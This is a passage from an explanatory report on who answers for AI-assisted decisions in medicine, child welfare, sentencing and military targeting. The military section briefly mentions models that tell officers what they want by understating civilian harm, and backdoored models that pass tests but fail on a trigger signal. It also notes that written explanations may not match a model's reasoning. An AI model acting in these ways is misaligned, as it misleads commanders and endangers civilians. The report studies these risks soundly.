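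The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from that category. In January 2026 the agency issued new guidance on where the line falls, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It replaced a 2022 version that critics thought imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software is excluded if it meets four criteria:

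- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations, without replacing or directing that judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

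Software that reads mammograms therefore remains a device. The FDA also does not accept that a doctor can independently review advice on a critical, urgent decision, partly because of automation bias under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from routine measurements can avoid device regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. The agency says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

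To satisfy the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was built on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as missing or corrupted inputs. Such a warning would have helped the social worker whose screen didn't show that hospital records were missing.

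The FDA's guidance is not binding, and it does not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. One of its criteria is whether the software is intended to let doctors review its advice independently, which does not guarantee that they will. The FDA may never have assessed how well excluded software works. The European court, by contrast, looked at how lenders used the credit score in practice.

The best-known American ruling on risk scores in criminal sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had received a six-year sentence after the judge saw a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the company would not reveal how the tool worked. The court allowed such scores, with limits. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's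 General Counsel, a score can't justify a longer or shorter sentence. It must also come with warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high-risk.

Judges would find it hard to act on these warnings. A judge who reads that a score may be too high for some defendants doesn't know how much to lower it. Figures would help more, for example that 45% of people with this score reoffended in the national data but only 30% did in Wisconsin. The rule on sentence length is also hard to enforce, because a judge who has seen a high score may be unable to ignore it. The court did tell judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence, so an appeal court can at least examine that explanation.

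### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In American malpractice trials, a jury usually decides whether a doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI. In the experiment, 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

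In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. They also surveyed German doctors, because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide the case. A higher score in the table means participants found the doctor's decision more reasonable.

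| | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, repeat | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting advice to give standard care than for accepting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, giving standard care instead did not clearly protect the doctor. Legal scholars had expected it to, since malpractice law has traditionally favoured standard care.

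Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Across two surveys of American adults, however, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The surveys used different recruitment companies, so this may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by researchers at Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall. More than 1,300 people judged two cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan, and they received varying information about AI. Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had missed the problem too than if it had found it. Telling them the AI's error rates also made them more lenient, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into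 clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

Penn State's account also covers a follow-up from March 2026, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% reached that conclusion, although the patient suffered the same injury in both versions.

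None of these participants sat through a trial, where they would have heard experts for each side and discussed the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can affect those cases too.

### The incentive to agree with the AI

Doctors who protect patients by rejecting bad AI advice are not sued for it, so the rejections that reach court are mostly those that turned out badly. Following the AI's advice can therefore look safer to a doctor who fears a lawsuit, even when the doctor thinks the advice is wrong.

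This can harm patients by making a doctor's action threshold lower than the one that is best for the patient. Suppose an AI flags a brain scan, but the radiologist thinks the chance of a bleed is only 1%. If an unnecessary follow-up scan does the patient 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed does 49, the best threshold for the patient is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, so the patient is better off without the follow-up. But suppose an unnecessary follow-up does the radiologist only 0.1 units of harm, while missing a bleed that the AI had flagged does 49, through lawsuits and lost reputation. The radiologist's own threshold is then about 0.2%, so the radiologist orders the scan.

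Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too serious for radiologists, and that patients face anxiety and extra tests as a result. Fear of blame can also discourage doctors from relying on AI. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about disagreeing with a tool that flagged a patient as suicidal, but one also expected to be at fault for trusting a machine if the patient then died.

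Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed, as well as on how jurors would judge the doctor afterwards. A doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous may therefore still face less legal risk by rejecting it. Malpractice law's incentive to follow advice does the most damage when the doctor has real but limited doubts.

The FDA does not regulate some software, on the understanding that doctors will use their own judgement, but jurors may punish doctors for doing so. The AI in the chemotherapy experiments had regulatory approval or was in routine use at the hospital, so jurors might be more forgiving of a doctor who rejected advice from a less established product.

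A hospital can reduce the pressure by stating in its policy that doctors may disagree with the AI, and by defending those who disagree and record why. It can also have radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's result. In the experiment this made jurors more lenient, and in other settings answering first has protected people from misleading advice. But reading first takes time, and a hospital that adopts it only to impress juries may end up with hurried readings that protect only the hospital.

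### Who should answer for what

Before using a system, an organisation should name an owner for each part of the process.

| Part | Possible owner | What the owner answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and threshold | The agency's head or an elected body | How many missed cases it accepts to avoid a false alarm |
| Model | The vendor's responsible manager | Accuracy, calibration and notice of changes |
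| Deployment | The manager of the service | Local testing, training, caseload and the authority to override |
| Single decision | The social worker, doctor or judge | Using the information and time they had with reasonable care |

A person responsible for something needs the power to change it. If the manager of the service can't hire staff or suspend the software, someone more senior should be responsible for the caseload. A contract can also undermine the division of responsibility if it lets the vendor withhold error rates or update the model without notice, because the manager then answers for risks they can't see. The agency should settle the manager's powers and these contract terms before it buys the system.

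### A record that lets a reviewer find the error

To find out what went wrong in a case, a reviewer needs to know what the system received, what it produced and what the person did with it. For the injured child, the record might read:

- **Input:** Notes of the phone call and the agency's own files. Hospital records did not load.
- **Model version:** 4.2, installed on 3 March, with a threshold of 10.
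- **Advice shown:** "Low risk: 4 out of 20", with no warning about missing records.
- **Decision and reason:** Closed after nine minutes. "Followed the score. Caller had not seen the child."

The reviewer first reruns version 4.2 on the same input. If the score isn't 4 again, the record is incomplete or the software's output varies between runs. Language models often vary in this way, so the system should save the exact words the social worker saw. The reviewer then adds the missing hospital records. If the score rises to 15, the failed connection and the lack of a warning on the screen explain much of the error. If it stays at 4 but version 4.1 gives a 13, the update is the likely cause.

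If every version gives a 4 with complete records, and about one child in 100 with that score is later injured, the system may have worked as intended. The reviewer should then ask whether the agency set the threshold in the right place. But if the screen had shown a 15 and the social worker had closed the report without giving a reason, the social worker would bear more responsibility.

Staff should give a short reason for their decision, whether they follow the advice or override it. If only overrides require an explanation, following the advice becomes the easier choice on a busy day. The form for recording reasons should also let staff report that they lacked the time or information to decide properly, and should send that report to the manager who can address the problem.

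Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for many disputes, such as malpractice cases, which can take years. An agency should keep the full record, and a working copy of each model version, for as long as someone can appeal or sue.

Reviewers should also look at a random sample of cases that ended well. If the social worker's colleagues closed most of their low-scoring reports just as quickly, without noticing that records were missing, disciplining that social worker will not protect other children.

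## Responsibility for military decisions

Unlike a social worker who closes a report because of an inaccurate score, an officer who approves an air strike means to destroy something and often to kill someone, so responsibility depends first on whether the attack was lawful.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on people who plan or approve an attack. They must distinguish civilians from military targets and aim only at military targets. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a time that endanger fewer civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains all three duties. The United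 States has not joined this treaty but accepts the core of these duties as binding.

The duties are the same when the advice comes from software. People are responsible for the legal judgements and can't pass that responsibility to a machine, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The law lets people rely on software for part of the work, but how far they may rely on it is unsettled.

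### What a score or a ranked list can contribute

| Duty | What a system can supply | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from military targets | How closely a building resembles known headquarters, and which reports mention it | Whether it is a military target today, and whether too much doubt remains |
| Weigh civilian harm against military advantage | An estimate of how many civilians are within the blast radius | What this attack would achieve, and whether the harm would be excessive |
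| Take feasible precautions | Weapons with a smaller blast, and hours when fewer people are nearby | Whether to wait, look again, warn residents or cancel |

The order of a ranked list shows only how the buildings on it compare with one another, so one will be at the top even if all of them are civilian.

A calibrated score has a clearer meaning than an uncalibrated one, but the law sets no percentage at which a building becomes a lawful target. An officer also can't attack a site just because its score is above an action threshold, because the duty to verify still applies. If a drone could look at the site again in ten minutes and the target isn't about to leave, the officer should normally wait, even if the expected loss from attacking at once looks acceptable.

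Software can estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, but it cannot judge whether that number is excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the day before an enemy column crosses it and almost none a week later. A developer could enter a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of civilian deaths for each enemy officer, and have the software rule out any attack that exceeds it. The software would then apply one judgement, made in advance, to every attack, and whoever made that judgement would share responsibility for the results.

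The estimate may also be wrong in ways the screen doesn't show. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that officers may apply the law to a description of the situation that they cannot test.

### One recommendation and the people behind it

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example of how such advice might reach a commander. Analysts ask the system to find targets. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images of hidden vehicles and local people's social media posts, then produces a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. A targeting officer picks a site and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move, so the officer asks for options that use only aircraft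 already nearby. The system points out that the weapon these aircraft carry has a larger blast and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The officer, a military lawyer and the commander then weigh the added risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

Suppose the estimate relies on a survey from two years ago, when a row of workshops near the site was empty. Families who fled fighting elsewhere now live there. The original weapon would not have reached the workshops, but the larger one does. The system predicts two civilian deaths, but the strike kills 30.

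| Who | What they can know | What they may face |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The images and reports behind the listing, and their dates | Discipline for careless work; prosecution for knowingly listing civilians as a target |
| Targeting officer | That the weapon has changed and the blast now reaches the workshops | Discipline for skipping a check; prosecution for knowingly planning an unlawful attack |
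| Lawyer | Whether the file supports the attack, but seldom whether the file is accurate | Professional or military discipline; prosecution for knowingly helping with an unlawful attack |
| Commander | The military advantage, the urgency, the alternatives and the checks that staff made | Discipline or dismissal; prosecution for ordering an unlawful attack or for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes |
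| Developer | How often the estimates are wrong, and which data go out of date | A lost contract or a lawsuit, although American law often protects military contractors |
| State | Patterns across thousands of strikes | Responsibility under international law, including a duty to compensate |

A court would judge the commander on the information reasonably available at the time. If the screen showed the survey's date, the commander and the targeting officer had a reason to doubt the estimate, especially after the blast radius grew. If the screen hid the date, more of the fault lies with the people who designed the display and those who accepted it.

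Probably nobody in this example committed a crime, because a war crime generally requires more than a mistake. After the Kunduz hospital bombing of 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, after concluding that they didn't know the building was a hospital. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for guilt in cases about attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who approves every recommendation unread, knowing that one in ten is wrong, might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's approach but not under the court's.

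Some faults are visible only to the developer or a specialist tester. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may produce the answers officers want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. An enemy could also tamper with a model so that it works normally in tests but fails when it receives a particular signal. Researchers have observed such problems in experiments, but the experiments don't show how common the problems are in military systems.

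In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling often protects a contractor from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The disclosure condition gives developers a legal reason to report known error rates, but it is less useful to victims abroad because American courts usually reject claims that arise from combat.

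When many people are involved, investigators may struggle to show whose decision caused the harm, a difficulty Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands problem". The state is still responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whichever officer made the mistake, although victims' families often have no court that can make it pay compensation.

### Why software is not a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. In the International Criminal Court's version, a prosecutor must prove that a commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crimes, knew or should have known about those crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

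The doctrine of command responsibility can't treat a targeting system as a subordinate, because it requires a subordinate's crime and the law recognises no crime by a machine. If the system lists a clinic as a barracks and everyone who handles the file reasonably believes it, a strike could kill 30 people without any crime for the commander to have prevented. The duty to punish doesn't fit either, because punishing software would deter nobody. A commander can switch off a faulty system, whereas retraining or court-martialling a lieutenant who keeps proposing bad targets also warns other lieutenants.

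Commanders are still responsible for their own decisions, including whether to use the system, how many targets to process in a day and which checks to require. If testers report that the system greatly underestimates civilian harm in crowded cities, and a commander keeps using it there without extra checks, a court or disciplinary board can examine that choice without deciding whether the software was a subordinate.

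Legislators could go further and make it an offence to keep using a system after clear signs that it recommends unlawful targets. Without the requirement for clear signs, the law would punish commanders for faults that no tester had found.

Command responsibility still applies when subordinates use the software. If officers approve targets they know are civilians, a commander who should have noticed and did nothing can be guilty. Logs may make this easier to prove, because a monthly report showing that nobody has ever rejected a target gives the commander a reason to investigate.

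### An American directive on weapons but not advice

The main US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the procedures under the directive are meant to ensure that such weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action for a commander.

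As a result, the rules can differ for two copies of the same software. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator. If the software that finds the targets is part of a missile launcher, the directive applies to it. If the software runs on a computer at headquarters and an officer passes the target to the launcher by phone, the directive covers the launcher but not the software. The law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's general AI principles still apply to that software, but the directive's requirements for testing and review don't.

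NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, could change this. It tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the memorandum also orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which could bring advisory software under the directive.

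An update could also weaken the existing safeguards, since the memorandum is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego asked how the new version would keep decision support systems' recommendations from causing attacks on friendly forces, and which staff were working to limit the harm these systems could do to civilians.

Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending on 24 July and that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 90 days ended on 3 September. Readers can check the Pentagon's directives website for a replacement before relying on the 2023 text.

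Congress can also set rules through its annual defence authorization act. Under the act for fiscal year 2026, a Pentagon team will develop a standard way to assess AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing of systems that contribute to the use of force in the meantime. The act for fiscal year 2027 is the first place to look for newer law on advisory systems.

### Three people in an office meant for ten

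In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the Pentagon oversees its use of AI. The Pentagon's central Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes guidance and provides training. The military services and defence agencies apply the guidance to their own projects.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the central office's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The ten posts included an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates responsible AI work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the military told GAO that collaboration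 could have helped with problems they ran into during those months.

GAO also asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four projects had no requirements that matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Respondents for three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and respondents for four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent said the Pentagon's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. Much targeting work depends on classified information, so the tools may be unavailable where mistakes would do the most harm.

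These ten projects can't represent the 378 or more across the Pentagon, and GAO did not examine whether any strike was lawful. Each service also has its own people overseeing military AI, in addition to the three staff. In nine of the ten projects, the service or agency had set up an oversight body or begun to. But an Air Force respondent described trouble with a vendor's secret model, and a service in that position needs somewhere to go for help.

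The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. But officials had told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the Pentagon restructured it. According to EconoTimes, Pentagon records listed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 responsible AI plan as unfinished in April 2026. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, connects the findings to weapons projects, which officials say don't always closely follow the guidelines.

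### Whether existing law is enough

There is a good case that the law needs enforcement more than new rules. The three duties already apply to every attack, so they can be enforced without waiting years for states to agree on a definition of AI. An officer must verify a target as far as feasible before approving it, whether the name came from an informant or a model. Special rules for AI could weaken this duty if they let commanders claim that completing a required checklist was enough. Command responsibility already gives senior officers a reason to supervise the people who use the software.

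Much then depends on which precautions are feasible given the circumstances and the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses to fight faster can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. It cites Project ASGARD as an example of this pressure for speed. Promoters of the British prototype, which was tested in Estonia in 2025, said it could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes.

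This argument is most convincing for targets that can't move. A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so if officers have only ten minutes to check it, that is probably because someone set a high daily quota of targets. The law's existing wording may be adequate, but an army that wants to follow it has to decide in advance how much checking each kind of target needs.

When commanders must decide quickly, their approval can become a formality. A commander who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an advisory system can then effectively become an autonomous weapon, with a person passively approving whatever it recommends. A careful headquarters and a careless one may use identical software, so a legal definition based only on the software's technical features would not distinguish between the two uses.

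A quick approval can still be based on careful work. If analysts have spent two days checking a site, the commander may need only two minutes to confirm that nothing has changed. A reviewer should therefore count the time everyone spent on the target, and find out whether any of it was spent looking for evidence that the site was civilian.

### Rules for systems that only advise

Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, unlike a weapon, which can be dangerous without any further human decision. Blanchard and Bruun therefore argue that safeguards for advisory systems should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Such systems also influence earlier stages of targeting, when staff set goals and build target lists, and rules for weapons largely don't cover those stages.

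Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend Directive 3000.09 to cover AI decision support systems. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack in which AI helped to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the process. The military would keep logs and readable records of the model's reasoning, and lawyers would review each system as they review a weapon. Their memo also recommends research on reliability and security, common standards for buying these systems, and training for operators, commanders and technical staff.

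If careful review took 20 minutes at each of three stages, reviewing 200 targets would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 people. The rule would therefore limit how many targets a small staff could approve, which is probably its greatest benefit and the main reason commanders would resist it. Naming one accountable person is fair only if that person has the time and authority to reject a target. The records of reasoning may also be less useful than they look, because a language model's written explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer. The memo calls for faithful explanations, but developers can't yet guarantee them.

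Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Blanchard and Bruun say it is unclear how far this covers advisory software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it covers systems that are built into weapon platforms or influence how forces use their weapons. The proposal for legal reviews would settle this question. One review before the first deployment would not be enough, because an update can change a model's advice.

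States also disagree about where to negotiate. Blanchard and Bruun compare three options:

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add advisory systems to existing talks on autonomous weapons | States can use a decade of expertise | The talks focus on weapons and say little about AI itself |
| Start a separate process | It can cover data, surveillance and earlier stages of targeting | It takes time and may produce conflicting rules |
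| Cover them only in general talks on military AI | It is flexible | The results may be too vague to prevent specific harms |

They think all three are defensible, but recommend that states consider a separate process, draw on the lessons of the weapons talks and commission research on what those talks left out.

The United Nations held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, under General Assembly resolution 80/58. In a briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules and guarantees in place. It argued that armies are testing these systems on the battlefield, and that withdrawing a faulty one later can't undo the deaths it has already contributed to. But governments that see AI as a decisive advantage are unlikely to stop while their rivals continue. Informal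 exchanges can set an agenda but don't produce binding rules. A national directive could take effect much sooner, although the government that issues it can withdraw it.

### What a reviewer can check

Well-documented AI advice could make attacks easier to review. In older headquarters, much of the reasoning behind a strike was lost because people shared it in phone calls and conversations. Software can record which images an officer opened, what the estimate was and when someone changed the weapon. Reviewers can then compare thousands of decisions and find faults they would miss by looking at one case at a time.

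This benefit depends on who can see the records. Human Rights Watch lists classification and trade secrets among the reasons people can't find out how a system produced its output. At a minimum, someone who has the necessary clearance and doesn't report to the commander should be able to read the records.

Suppose such a reviewer receives a log of 300 recommendations and a file of reports of civilian harm.

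| Check | Finding | Question for the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per target | 4 minutes on average, although reading the evidence takes 10 | Who set the number of targets, and which evidence did officers skip? |
| Rejection rate | 3 of 300 | How many of the approved targets were wrong? |
| Age of the data | 14 months on average | What has changed at these sites since then? |
| Independent sources | Three reports per target, but two use the same intercepted call | What else supports the target? |
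| Investigation after harm | 2 investigations after 12 credible reports | Why did the other 10 reports not lead to one? |

Review time is only a rough measure, because a file can be open without anyone reading it. The reviewer should look at fixed and moving targets separately, since an average can hide checks that were hurried even though the target was a building and couldn't move.

An independent team could test whether a low rejection rate reflects good advice by fully re-examining 60 of the 297 approved targets, chosen at random. If the evidence failed to support 3 of the 60, the estimated error rate would be 5%, or about 15 of the 297. If the three rejections were correct, officers would have caught only about 3 of 18 errors. Because the sample is small, the true number of bad approvals could be anywhere from about 3 to 41, but even 3 would justify a larger check.

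The age of the data depends on when someone last observed the site, not when the database was last updated. If 2% of buildings change use each year, about 7 of the 300 sites will have changed in 14 months, and about 29 in five years. The rate may be much higher in a war zone, because displaced people move into empty buildings. A missing date should count as a failed check. In the workshop example, a rule requiring a recent image whenever the blast radius grew could have revealed the families.

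To count independent sources, the reviewer has to trace each report back to the original observation. Suppose each source is wrong about one site in ten. Three independent sources will all be wrong about only one site in 1,000, but sources that repeat the same intercepted call will all be wrong about one in ten, however many reports the screen displays.

The law of armed conflict requires states to investigate suspected war crimes, but an army also needs to investigate honest mistakes to prevent more of them. Investigators should interview survivors and local doctors where they can, because aerial video may not show who was inside a building. They should also search the current target list for the same fault. If an outdated survey led to a strike on displaced families, for example, other targets may rely on the same survey, and the commander should suspend attacks on those targets until someone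 has rechecked them.
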